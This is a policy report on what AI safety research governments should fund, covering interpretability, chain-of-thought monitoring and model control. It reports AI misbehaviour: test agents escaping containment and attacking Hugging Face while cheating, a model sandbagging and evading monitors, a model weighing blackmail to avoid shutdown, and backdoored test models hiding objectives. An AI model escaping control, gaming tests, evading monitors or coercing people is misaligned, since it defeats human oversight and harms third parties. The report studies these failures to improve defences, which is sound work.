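AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models reliable. If a hospital's AI purchasing agent keeps ordering ten times too much of a blood thinner, the hospital will switch to another company's agent. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three reasons companies do safety research: it can improve their reputation, help them comply with regulation, and make their products more useful. For example, researchers first developed a safety technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It also made chatbots more helpful, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it.

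Delaney and his co-authors sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on better use of human feedback, 24% on the internal workings of models and 13% on robustness. None were on controlling models that might have the wrong goals. By this count, companies were neglecting only one of the three White House priorities, control, and only in this narrow sense. But companies probably do more robustness research than they publish, because robustness papers, unlike most interpretability papers, may help attackers.

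Kraprayoon (2025) divides the research differently in a Federation of American Scientists memo, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*. He expected companies to fix failures that customers notice or can sue over. He thought they would do too little fundamental research on unexpected abilities, and too little work on protecting AI infrastructure from hostile states or on the dangers of many agents interacting. For example, if a rumour of a drug shortage reached the AI purchasing agents of 500 hospitals and each sensibly ordered a little extra, together they could cause a real shortage. No agent would have malfunctioned and no hospital would have a reason to complain to its supplier, so it is unclear who would pay for research to prevent this.

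The case for public money can thus be strong for one robustness project and weak for another. DARPA applies the case more broadly, arguing that the research challenges in AI Forge lack immediate commercial payoff and that industry therefore underfunds them. This is plausible for research on agents that must keep information at different levels of secrecy apart, but less so for research on stopping an agent partway through a task, because any business that uses agents would want to be able to do that.

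Where companies do too little research, the state can encourage rivals to share the cost, as the chip makers did in SEMATECH, or make companies liable for the harm their models cause. Public funding makes most sense where these remedies would fail, as with the 500 hospitals. It also makes sense for research into whether a company's own safeguards work, since the company may not want to publish the answer.

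### What three think tanks wanted to fund

Three Washington think tanks gave the government different criteria in 2025. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* recommended research that informs policy, helps officials carry it out, supports foundational AI research, or lacks "commercial incentives for prioritization or publication". The mention of publication is useful because a company may do excellent research on its models and keep the results to itself. A public project that repeats the work and publishes it can then be worth the money.

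The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) put more emphasis on security. Its *Response to OSTP RFI* proposed four goals: better security, reliability and capability assessment of models; secure supply chains and infrastructure; ways to monitor adversaries' AI; and research on systems of many agents. When the Action Plan came out, Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed its three priorities but wanted officials to add other subjects, "especially ones that are neglected by industry".

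The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) disagreed with this whole approach. Its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* criticized the 2023 plan for concentrating on reducing risk and proposed "unlocking AI" as the new goal. ITIF gave the example of a chatbot that the Veterans Health Administration was testing to inform patients with diabetes. Engineers know many ways to make it more reliable, such as improving its document search or having it flag uncertainty, but little research shows which matter most. ITIF wanted the government to fund that research, along with work on producing better data, including artificial patient records.

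CNAS, IAPS and ITIF could all support some interpretability research. CNAS wants it for much the same reasons as the White House, and ITIF would presumably welcome a study that linked a model's design to its reliability. They would disagree about other projects. IAPS would fund methods for tracking the abilities of Chinese models, and CNAS probably would too because such methods inform policy, but ITIF would have little reason to under its criteria. ITIF would fund the comparison of chatbot designs, while IAPS might leave it to the companies that sell chatbots. A study of 500 purchasing agents fits IAPS's list best.

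Neglect is the best of these criteria for deciding who should pay, since a project can be very useful and still not need public money. ITIF is right that a safer system is not necessarily one that people can use, but chatbot makers also want people to use their products, so ITIF would need to explain which useful research these companies will not do. CNAS's support for AI in biotechnology has a similar problem, because it names drug discovery, where CNAS acknowledges that AI is already commercially significant.

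### What 53 experts thought

IAPS also organised the most detailed attempt to rank research areas. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published in them, to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 responded, between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the others worked for companies or non-profits.

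The experts rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and his co-authors multiplied the two average ratings and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. The table shows the top four areas, the last, and some relevant to the three priorities.

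| Rank | Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 | 19.70 |
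| 13 | Checking whether interpretability methods work | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| 15 | Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| 60 | Working out what the parts of a model do | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| 65 | Resisting small malicious changes to inputs | 3.25 (4) | 3.00 | 9.75 |
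| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The experts rated the control areas highly. In interpretability, they liked research that checks existing methods but disagreed sharply about taking models apart to see what each piece does. They gave adversarial robustness low ratings, although the White House chose it as a priority two months after the survey came out. They may have thought that a tricked chatbot rarely does enough damage to meet the survey's definition of severe harm. That would be less true of an agent that can spend money or run software, so experts might rate robustness higher today.

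The exact ranks mean little because so few people rated each area. Only three experts rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the sample is small and that respondents may have favoured their own subjects, yet in their advice to funders they claim "strong expert consensus" for some of the top areas. They are also encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, though most researchers would probably say that about their own field.

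Twenty of the 29 unranked areas concern fairness, ethics, privacy or accountability. They are unranked because too few people rated them, so a funder should not conclude that experts thought them unimportant. Testing how well AI can do AI research is unranked for the same reason.

The choice of $10 million over two years also affected the results. Protecting AI systems from tampering by suppliers scored 4.57 for importance but only 3.00 for tractability, and an agency with more money and time might reasonably rate it as more tractable. Above all, the experts did not rate how neglected each area was, so they may have ranked an area highly even if companies were about to solve its problems anyway.

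### Scoring four projects

Four imaginary projects illustrate the effect of neglect. Their importance and tractability scores below are the survey's averages for the relevant areas. The neglect scores are invented, and a 5 means that nobody else would do the work. Blocking jailbreaks gets 1 because attackers keep embarrassing companies with them, and monitoring agents gets 2 because customers want it. Companies do a lot of interpretability research but have less reason to show that their methods fail, so checking those methods gets 3. Supply chain security gets 4 because it requires many companies to cooperate.

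| Project | Importance | Tractability | Neglect | Total if neglect has weight 0 | Total if neglect has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 2 | 8.89 (1st) | 10.89 (3rd) |
| Checking interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 3 | 8.38 (2nd) | 11.38 (2nd) |
| Supply chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 4 | 7.57 (3rd) | 11.57 (1st) |
| Blocking jailbreaks | 3.75 | 3.25 | 1 | 7.00 (4th) | 8.00 (4th) |

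Changing one weight moves supply chain security from third place to first and monitoring from first to third. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them gives the same two rankings. But if an official gave supply chain security a 3 for neglect, it would drop back to third even with the new weight. A funder should therefore be wary of small differences in the totals. It can be more confident about a project whose place hardly changes, such as the jailbreak project, which is last in both rankings. The scores are most useful for showing officials what they disagree about. Two officials who rank monitoring differently may agree on its importance but disagree about what companies will do next year.

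### Objections to public funding

Public money may replace what companies would have spent on the same research. If an agency spends $10 million on monitoring and companies respond by cutting $4 million from their own work on it, total spending rises by only $6 million. The concern is reasonable, because members of SEMATECH may well have reduced their own research spending. The White House's 2028 budget memo also warns against crowding fields where private capital is abundant.

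Applicants' answers about whether they could do the research without the grant are unreliable, so a funder could check whether the proposals it narrowly rejected went ahead anyway. If most of the 41 teams that Britain's Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund found money elsewhere and did the same research, many of the winners could probably have done so too. This comparison would be cheap but imperfect, because the winners presumably had better proposals.

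Additionality also depends on the supply of researchers. O'Brien and colleagues say the field is short of them, so a new grant may only move an expert from one safety project to another. Training early-career researchers, as Kraprayoon proposes, is slower but adds more in the end. Public money that replaces company money can still add to public knowledge if a university publishes results that a company would have kept secret.

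Critics also worry that safety research makes models more capable. Training on human feedback did so, and Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. One expert in the IAPS survey had the same worry about forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area. ITIF would see this as a benefit, but it is a drawback for those who think capabilities are already advancing too fast for safety research to keep up.

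Public research meant to make AI safer can also improve the models companies sell. Most public projects are too small to matter next to the $109 billion that, by CNAS's figure, American firms invested in AI in 2024, but a single technique can spread to every company, as human feedback did. The stronger case for funding such research is that projects differ in how much they help developers. A test for whether an interpretability method works probably helps a developer less than a new training method does. Officials can ask who else would use a result and favour projects whose main use is to find or prevent failures, though they will sometimes guess wrong. Refusing to fund any research that might improve models would rule out much of the work on control, because a model that does what people intend is also a better product.

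Another complaint is that a national security programme leaves out harm to civilians. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with subjects such as medical and financial use, misinformation and persuasion. The study searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so it may have missed some relevant papers, but the share would be low even if it had missed half.

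Some of the programme's methods may carry over to civilian uses. A monitor for a military supply agent, for example, might work in a hospital with few changes. But a defence programme is unlikely to study whether a companion chatbot encourages lonely teenagers to harm themselves, as some lawsuits against Character.AI allege. More grants would not be enough either. University researchers have less commercial reason to avoid these subjects, yet only 6% of their papers covered them. Strauss and colleagues think the main obstacle is that companies hold the records of how people use their models, and they want outside researchers to have access to those records.

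The field may move too fast for officials to predict which technique will work, but they only need to predict which problems will still matter and which ones companies will leave alone. The White House wants the research plan to cover three to five years, yet even the IAPS survey was out of date in places when it appeared, and the experts suggested 16 areas that it had left out. Kraprayoon recommends a yearly public survey of progress, and DARPA plans to revise AI Forge's list of challenges every six months.

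Judgements about neglect need the most frequent revision. Delaney and his co-authors found no company papers on controlling untrustworthy models published up to July 2024. By May 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind had endorsed the approach. An agency that had scored the subject 5 for neglect in 2024 would have had to reassess that score before awarding its first grants.

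## Interpretability research: what to fund and how to judge progress

Interpretability methods differ in cost, in what access to a model they require, and in how well they have performed in tests. An agency that funded them all equally would be spending money on some that have disappointed their own developers.

### Reading a model's internal state

A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers. It passes the list through many layers, each of which changes the numbers, and uses the final list to predict the next word. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these numbers, called activations, at any layer. Activations are unlabeled, so researchers must work out what they represent.

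The method that needs the least computing is a probe. Suppose the hospital with the purchasing agent wants to know whether the agent's model registers that a supplier's message is suspicious. A researcher labels a few thousand messages as suspicious or ordinary and records the model's activations as it reads them. A simple formula multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and the researcher adjusts the weights until suspicious messages get high totals and ordinary ones get low totals. A probe can test only for what the researcher thought to look for.

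A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second neural network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which may have more than 100,000. Training rewards it for reproducing the activations accurately and for using few entries. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry most strongly. If these are all about drug shortages, they call the entry a "shortage" feature. The method is attractive because the dictionary might contain something nobody had thought to look for.

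Researchers draw an attribution graph to see how features combine. For one prompt, they estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and leave out the weak connections. For the tenfold order of blood thinner, the graph might lead from an old note through the "shortage" feature to the quantity ordered. The graph will omit any important feature that the dictionary lacks.

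### Why Google DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders

In an earlier progress report, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice by trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards). The final test had 3,850 examples with unfamiliar jailbreaks, along with harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

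An ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the final test, where 1 means ranking every harmful request above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. No single feature from the sparse autoencoders could sort even the training examples properly. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

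Other tests were also discouraging. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods did as well as sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recalled that good results kept disappearing once they searched hard for a strong alternative. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

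Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept the method as a tool. It had helped them check their data. One feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to classify text as harmless because it contained a question mark.

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the DeepMind experiment was not a fair test of the dictionaries. He thought it tested whether detectors cope better with unfamiliar examples when they depend on only a few concepts, and that the arguments for expecting this were somewhat weak. Even a perfect dictionary might therefore not do much better than a probe. That is a good reason not to give up on the method because of one task, but a funder does not have to settle why it did worse.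 If applicants propose to detect harmful requests with a sparse autoencoder, the agency can ask them to compare it with a probe first.

### From correlation to cause

Even a probe that scores 0.999 shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Suppose researchers find that the "shortage" feature is active whenever the hospital's agent orders too much. The feature may cause the large orders. But if the wards send urgent messages that both mention a shortage and ask for more supplies, the agent may be responding to the requested quantity instead. The feature would then follow events without affecting them, like a scoreboard at a game, an image from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). To tell the difference, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the order changes.

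Anthropic's researchers did this on a large scale in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper that the summary describes. They looked for internal patterns linked to words that a model might say, now or later. The derivative ∂*h*_final/∂*h* measures how a small change in *h*, the list of activations at one layer, would affect *h*_final, the list at the last layer. The researchers averaged this derivative over 1,000 prompts and translated the result into words, which gave them a ranked list of words for any point in the model's processing.

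In one experiment, the researchers asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was at the top of the list just before the model answered. When they replaced the "soccer" pattern with an equally strong "rugby" pattern, it answered "rugby". They also asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared on the list, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changed the answer from 8 to 6.

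The most informative experiment split the model's representation of each concept into two parts: the word-linked patterns, which made up only 6 to 7% of the representation's variance, and everything else. The researchers swapped each part in turn, adjusting the changes to be equally large, and checked whether the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers. It did in 59% of trials when they swapped the word-linked part and in 5% when they swapped the rest. The rest also carried information about the concept, so a probe might well have detected it, but changing it hardly affected the model's answers.

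Such interventions can also improve safety tests. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down, and it never attempted blackmail. While it read the scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the list. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. The evidence is not conclusive, because suppressing several patterns at once may push a model into a state it would never reach in ordinary use.

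The method only finds concepts that have a name in the model's vocabulary of words and word fragments. It does not show how the concepts relate to each other, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. But Anthropic published its code and a demonstration on open models, so a public funder could pay a university to check whether the findings hold for those models.

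### Watching behaviour and written reasoning

Researchers can answer some questions about a model without access to its internals. For example, they can delete a note from the hospital agent's records and run the week again to test whether the note affected the agent's behavior, although this doesn't show how the model used the note.

Many models also write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they act. A person or another model can check it for signs of trouble. This method is cheap and has caught real misbehaviour, but it works only while the reasoning stays readable and reflects what the model does. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

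A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling the content of its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. It could deliberately do badly in evaluations without OpenAI's monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

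These results show that monitors would be less reliable if a future model had a reason to hide something. They do not establish that Astra hides its reasoning in normal use, because OpenAI obtained them mostly by instructing Astra to evade the monitors, and found that the model broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI concluded that the field needs ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

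Companies can also design models in ways that make their reasoning harder to read. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass its activations through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning, but funders cannot count on one. A five-year programme that relied entirely on chains of thought could have nothing left to study when companies released their next models, so it would be safer to fund some work on activations as well.

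### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers rarely know what is wrong with a real model, so they can't easily tell whether a method has found every flaw. They can address this by planting a flaw and asking people who don't know about it to search the model.

Anthropic did this in a 2025 auditing study. Models learn partly from reward models, which are programs that score their answers. The researchers trained a model to exploit supposed biases in those programs, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then searched for the hidden objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). This showed that people can find a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to measure how much any one method helped. Marks, the study's first author, later pointed out that searching the training data by meaning, which requires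 no interpretability, had also worked well.

In a July 2026 paper, Anthropic applied its new method to the same model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the model was asked what 17 times 23 is, and they never appeared in a version without the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

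Human teams are expensive and cannot search the same model again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as praising the work of Anthropic researchers while responding normally to everyone else. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. The agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools.

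The agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours through ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many openings, which the target continued as plain text, and it worked without access to activations. Tools that used activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the group of models that was easiest to audit. On the hardest group, they lowered it slightly, and no tool of either kind raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

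One example shows why it matters to compare interpretability tools with tools that work from outside the model. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user raised specific legislation. On one of these models, conversation alone revealed this behaviour in one of 16 runs, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised the number to eight. That would have looked like a major success for interpretability if reported alone, but two tools that worked from outside the model succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

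Inside access may still be useful despite these results. The agent often failed to follow up good evidence, so a better agent or a human expert might get more out of the same tools. Planted flaws may also differ from those that arise by accident. The study most clearly supports paying for more test models, because without them a funder would have to rely on the developers' claims that a tool works.

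### Full understanding or useful tools

Some researchers hope to understand a large model completely, so that they could list everything it represents and check that none of it is dangerous. Marks calls this plan "enumerative safety" and thinks many people valued sparse autoencoders as a step towards it. There is a sound reason to want a complete account, since only that could rule out flaws in the parts of a model that a partial tool doesn't cover.

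Such an account may not be possible. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model contains a definite set of "true concepts" for researchers to find. They would settle for tools that are good enough to debug a strange failure or reveal that a model is faking good behaviour. They argue that if a method will eventually do great things, it should already do something new today. Defenders of the larger ambition could reply that early microscopes would have failed that test for many practical purposes. Smith and colleagues admit that they cannot easily tell a fundamental defect from one that further work would fix.

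Marks favors partial tools but expects different things from them. He estimates that about 35% of interpretability's value lies in finding problems nobody anticipated, and he sees most of the rest in correcting known problems when researchers lack the data to isolate them. For instance, a model may have learned to give the answer a person believes is right, while its developers want the answer that the model's own information supports. If the two answers were the same in every training example, the examples alone could not separate the two behaviors, but a researcher who found both mechanisms inside the model could suppress the unwanted one. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would come up often, since developers who tried hard could usually collect better data.

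Partial tools are the better main aim for a public programme because officials can test them, while there is still no way to measure progress towards a complete account of how a model works. But methods that work from outside the model may stop being enough as models get better at evading them. A smaller share of the money could go to basic research on how models represent and combine concepts. The agency would expect this research to produce discoveries rather than a finished tool.

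### What the five AI Forge challenges need

DARPA sets universities five challenges in interpretability in its guide for AI Forge. It does not list the resources each challenge requires, but readers can infer most of these resources from the questions it asks.

| Challenge | What it needs most |
|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of behaviour and predict failures from them | Open models at first, then inside access to frontier models and the compute to study them |
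| Explain failures that develop over many steps, without inside access | Complete records of long runs, the means to repeat them, and shared cases with known causes |
| Generate explanations automatically for different users | Compute, and shared tests of whether an explanation is true |
| Explain how an agent plans, uses tools and updates its memory | Open agents that researchers can record in full, and sometimes earlier versions of the model |
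| Evaluate AI systems that do scientific research | Shared tests, scientists' time, and ordinary access to frontier models |

Only the challenge on internal causes depends heavily on companies opening their best models. Even for that challenge, an agency can start without waiting for the companies, because researchers can develop methods on open models and ask for frontier access once they have something worth trying. But the agency should not assume that a method will carry over to frontier models, since tools in AuditBench that helped with one group of models were useless or harmful with another.

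DARPA recognises that the automatic explanations may read well and be false. A hospital pharmacist who gets a clear but wrong reason for the tenfold order is worse off than one who gets none, because she may stop looking for the real one. Research that only produces more explanations would add to this problem, so part of the money has to go to checking them.

The challenge on scientific research has little to do with interpretability. Its aim is to judge whether an AI system's results are correct when they go beyond what human experts know. This is important, but researchers could do it without learning why the system produced those results. Counting the challenge as interpretability would inflate the total for interpretability, as mislabelled projects did for nanotechnology.

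Nearly every row of the table requires shared tests and materials, and no university has much reason to maintain them for the others. The Federation of American Scientists' *What’s Progress and What’s Not in the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* made similar recommendations in 2025, calling for open resources, standard benchmarks, common tasks and user-centred research. It also called for research agreements with AI companies.

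### DARPA's earlier Explainable AI programme

DARPA funded this kind of work through its Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017 and ran for about four years. The programme aimed to make machine-learning systems easier to explain without making them much less accurate. It also aimed to help users understand the systems and judge when to trust them. DARPA paid a separate team to study the psychology of explanation and required the technical teams to test their explanations on people.

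In the programme's user studies, people generally liked having explanations, but the explanations did not always help them perform better. They helped more when the task was difficult or the AI system was wrong, and explanations that took too much effort to read could hinder users. An agency should therefore measure whether users make better decisions, since a pharmacist could be satisfied with an explanation and still approve an order she should have stopped.

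The programme left behind researchers experienced in the subject and a public collection of software. Much of the software was for systems that classified images or acted in simulations, so it is of limited use for explaining a language model that works for hours with dozens of tools. The user studies remain more useful, because people still have to read an explanation and decide what to do.

### Setting a milestone

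Suppose an agency wants a tool that detects hidden flaws in models, and its milestone is that the tool must catch 90% of flawed models and wrongly flag no more than 10% of sound ones. If only 5 of 100 models are flawed, a tool that just meets this milestone will, on average, catch 4.5 of them and wrongly flag 9.5 of the 95 sound models. Only about a third of its 14 alarms will be right.

The result depends mainly on the rate of false alarms:

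| Sound models wrongly flagged | False alarms among 95 sound models | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 32% |
| 5% | 4.75 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.95 | 83% |

The share also depends on how common flaws are, which nobody knows for real models. If only one model in 100 were flawed, about one in 12 alarms from a tool with a 10% false-alarm rate would be correct.

A tool whose alarms are right a third of the time can still be useful if an alarm only leads to a closer look. Experts would examine 14 models instead of 100 and still see most of the flawed ones. The same tool would be a poor basis for blocking a model's release. The agency should therefore decide what an alarm will lead to before it chooses a performance target.

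For a decision as serious as delaying a release, a plan could require the tool to catch at least 90% of flawed models and wrongly flag at most 1% of sound ones. Outsiders should run the test on models that the tool's developers have never seen. The tool should also beat the best method that doesn't use the model's internals, given the same amount of time. Otherwise there would be little reason to pay for access to them. It should also identify the flaw so that engineers know what to repair.

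AuditBench in its present form could not test whether a tool meets such a target. All 56 of its models have a planted behaviour, so it does not measure how often a tool would wrongly flag a model without one. Its agent could also make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. A stricter test would allow one or two guesses and include many models without a planted behaviour. Those models should have had some harmless extra training, so that a tool could not pass simply by detecting modification.

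To be 95% confident that a tool's false-alarm rate was below 1%, testers would need about 300 sound models, even if the tool raised no false alarms. A 5% limit would require only about 60, so it would be a reasonable target for the programme's first two years. The agency could use that time to build the larger collection and keep part of it secret for the final test.

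## Model control research: what to fund and how to judge progress

Interpretability research might explain the hospital agent's tenfold order, whereas control research is about preventing such an order or stopping it in time. Officials who want to fund control research must first define "control", because the word has two meanings that lead to different projects.

### Two meanings of control

DARPA uses "control" broadly, to cover both well-behaved models and the safeguards around them. Researchers commonly use it for the safeguards only, which should hold even if the model is working against them. UK AISI argues that nobody can yet guarantee that highly capable systems will act as people intend, and that the usual protections against misuse are not built to withstand a model that deliberately undermines them. When it announced the Alignment Project, UK AISI gave two examples of control in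 the narrow sense: restricting what a system can do and having other models oversee it.

Suppose an agency offers $10 million for research on controlling purchasing agents. Under the broad meaning of control, a team could train the agent to understand better what the pharmacist wants, then count how often its orders match her wishes. Under the narrow meaning, that project would not qualify, because the agency wants protection in case such training fails. Instead, one team would build safeguards around the agent, and a second team would test them with an agent that tries to place harmful orders. Evaluators would measure how much harm gets through and how much useful work the safeguards prevent. They need both measurements because a safeguard could stop every harmful order by blocking all orders, including those the hospital needs.

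The same result can also be good under one of the two meanings and bad under the other. An agent that follows instructions 99.9% of the time is very reliable if its mistakes are random, but if it chooses when to disobey, the other 0.1% may include the most important instructions.

The Alignment Project put training research and containment research under separate questions. AI Forge combines them and accepts only one proposal per university in each cycle, on one challenge. A university with strong groups in both areas therefore has to choose between them, and the programme could end up with only training projects without anyone having decided that. Funders could avoid this by stating in each call whether applicants should assume that the model is trustworthy.

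### What failed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Without being told to, some of the agents escaped from their isolated test environments, got into parts of OpenAI's research systems and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that they were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere.

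OpenAI had tested the containment, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. The company also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests or use the protections it gives its customers. In a later experiment, running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

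Staff also missed warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent getting forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff looked into a security alert on 27 June and decided the test did not need to stop.

Training and test design made the incident worse. During training, agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing off-limits systems. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. The incident supports funding both kinds of control research, because better-behaved agents would not have attacked and better safeguards would have stopped them.

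OpenAI investigated the attack with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Three other researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote in a shorter account, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the three took no payment. But their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. The public therefore still has no independent assessment of whether the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned repairs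 will, which are the questions that matter most for control research.

METR has since called for investigations into root causes. These could include removing parts of a model's training data to see how its behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A public funder could pay for such work, but only the company that developed the model can provide the data.

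OpenAI's changes include stricter isolation and training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken. The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI used what it knew about the incident to improve these monitors, so they would probably do less well against something new. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, which is another reason for caution.

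### The five control challenges

The first of the five control challenges in DARPA's guide to AI Forge is to build steerable models that detect the limits of their competence and defer to a person for guidance when the stakes are high. A model can end up with the wrong goal in two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing, for example by training the purchasing agent never to run out of stock, so that it learns to hoard. Or the agent may learn a habit that works only in training. If every urgent request in training was genuine, it may later fill a duplicate request without checking.

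Asking too often defeats the purpose. If the agent places 1,000 orders a day and queries 5% of the sound ones, the pharmacist gets about 50 unnecessary questions and will soon approve them without reading. Researchers still have to show that a model's estimate of its own uncertainty is reliable in unfamiliar situations, where it most needs to ask. An agent can also recognise a limit and still cross it. In July one agent noted that it should not attack Hugging Face and paused, but carried on when another agent gave it the go-ahead.

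The second challenge is recording where a system's parts came from. The hospital's agent may combine one company's model, another's software and training examples written by a third company's AI, any of which could change overnight. DARPA wants a verifiable record that would show the hospital exactly what is running and what has changed since the last version. Complete records may slow updates and reveal trade secrets. A digital signature shows only who supplied a component and that nobody has altered it since, so DARPA also suggests comparing how successive versions behave. Researchers lack evidence that such comparisons catch the changes that matter.

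Secure containment is the challenge closest to the narrow meaning of control, because DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy. A completely sealed agent would be useless. The hospital's agent has to reach suppliers and stock records, but each opening may have a flaw. In July the agents got out through a service that OpenAI had deliberately made available to them. The main unknown is how long containment that works against today's models will keep working as models improve, so a funder should pay to repeat the tests with each new generation.

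An agent can still go wrong within its limits, so the fourth challenge is to correct it while it is running, for instance by withdrawing a tool or overriding its instructions. Acting faster leaves less time to be certain that intervention is needed. A 30-minute rule would probably have been quick enough in July, when the attack developed over days, but it would be too slow to stop a single purchase. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. An automatic system will sometimes halt an order for a drug that a patient needs, so researchers should report both how often they succeed in stopping an agent and how often an interrupted agent safely resumes its task.

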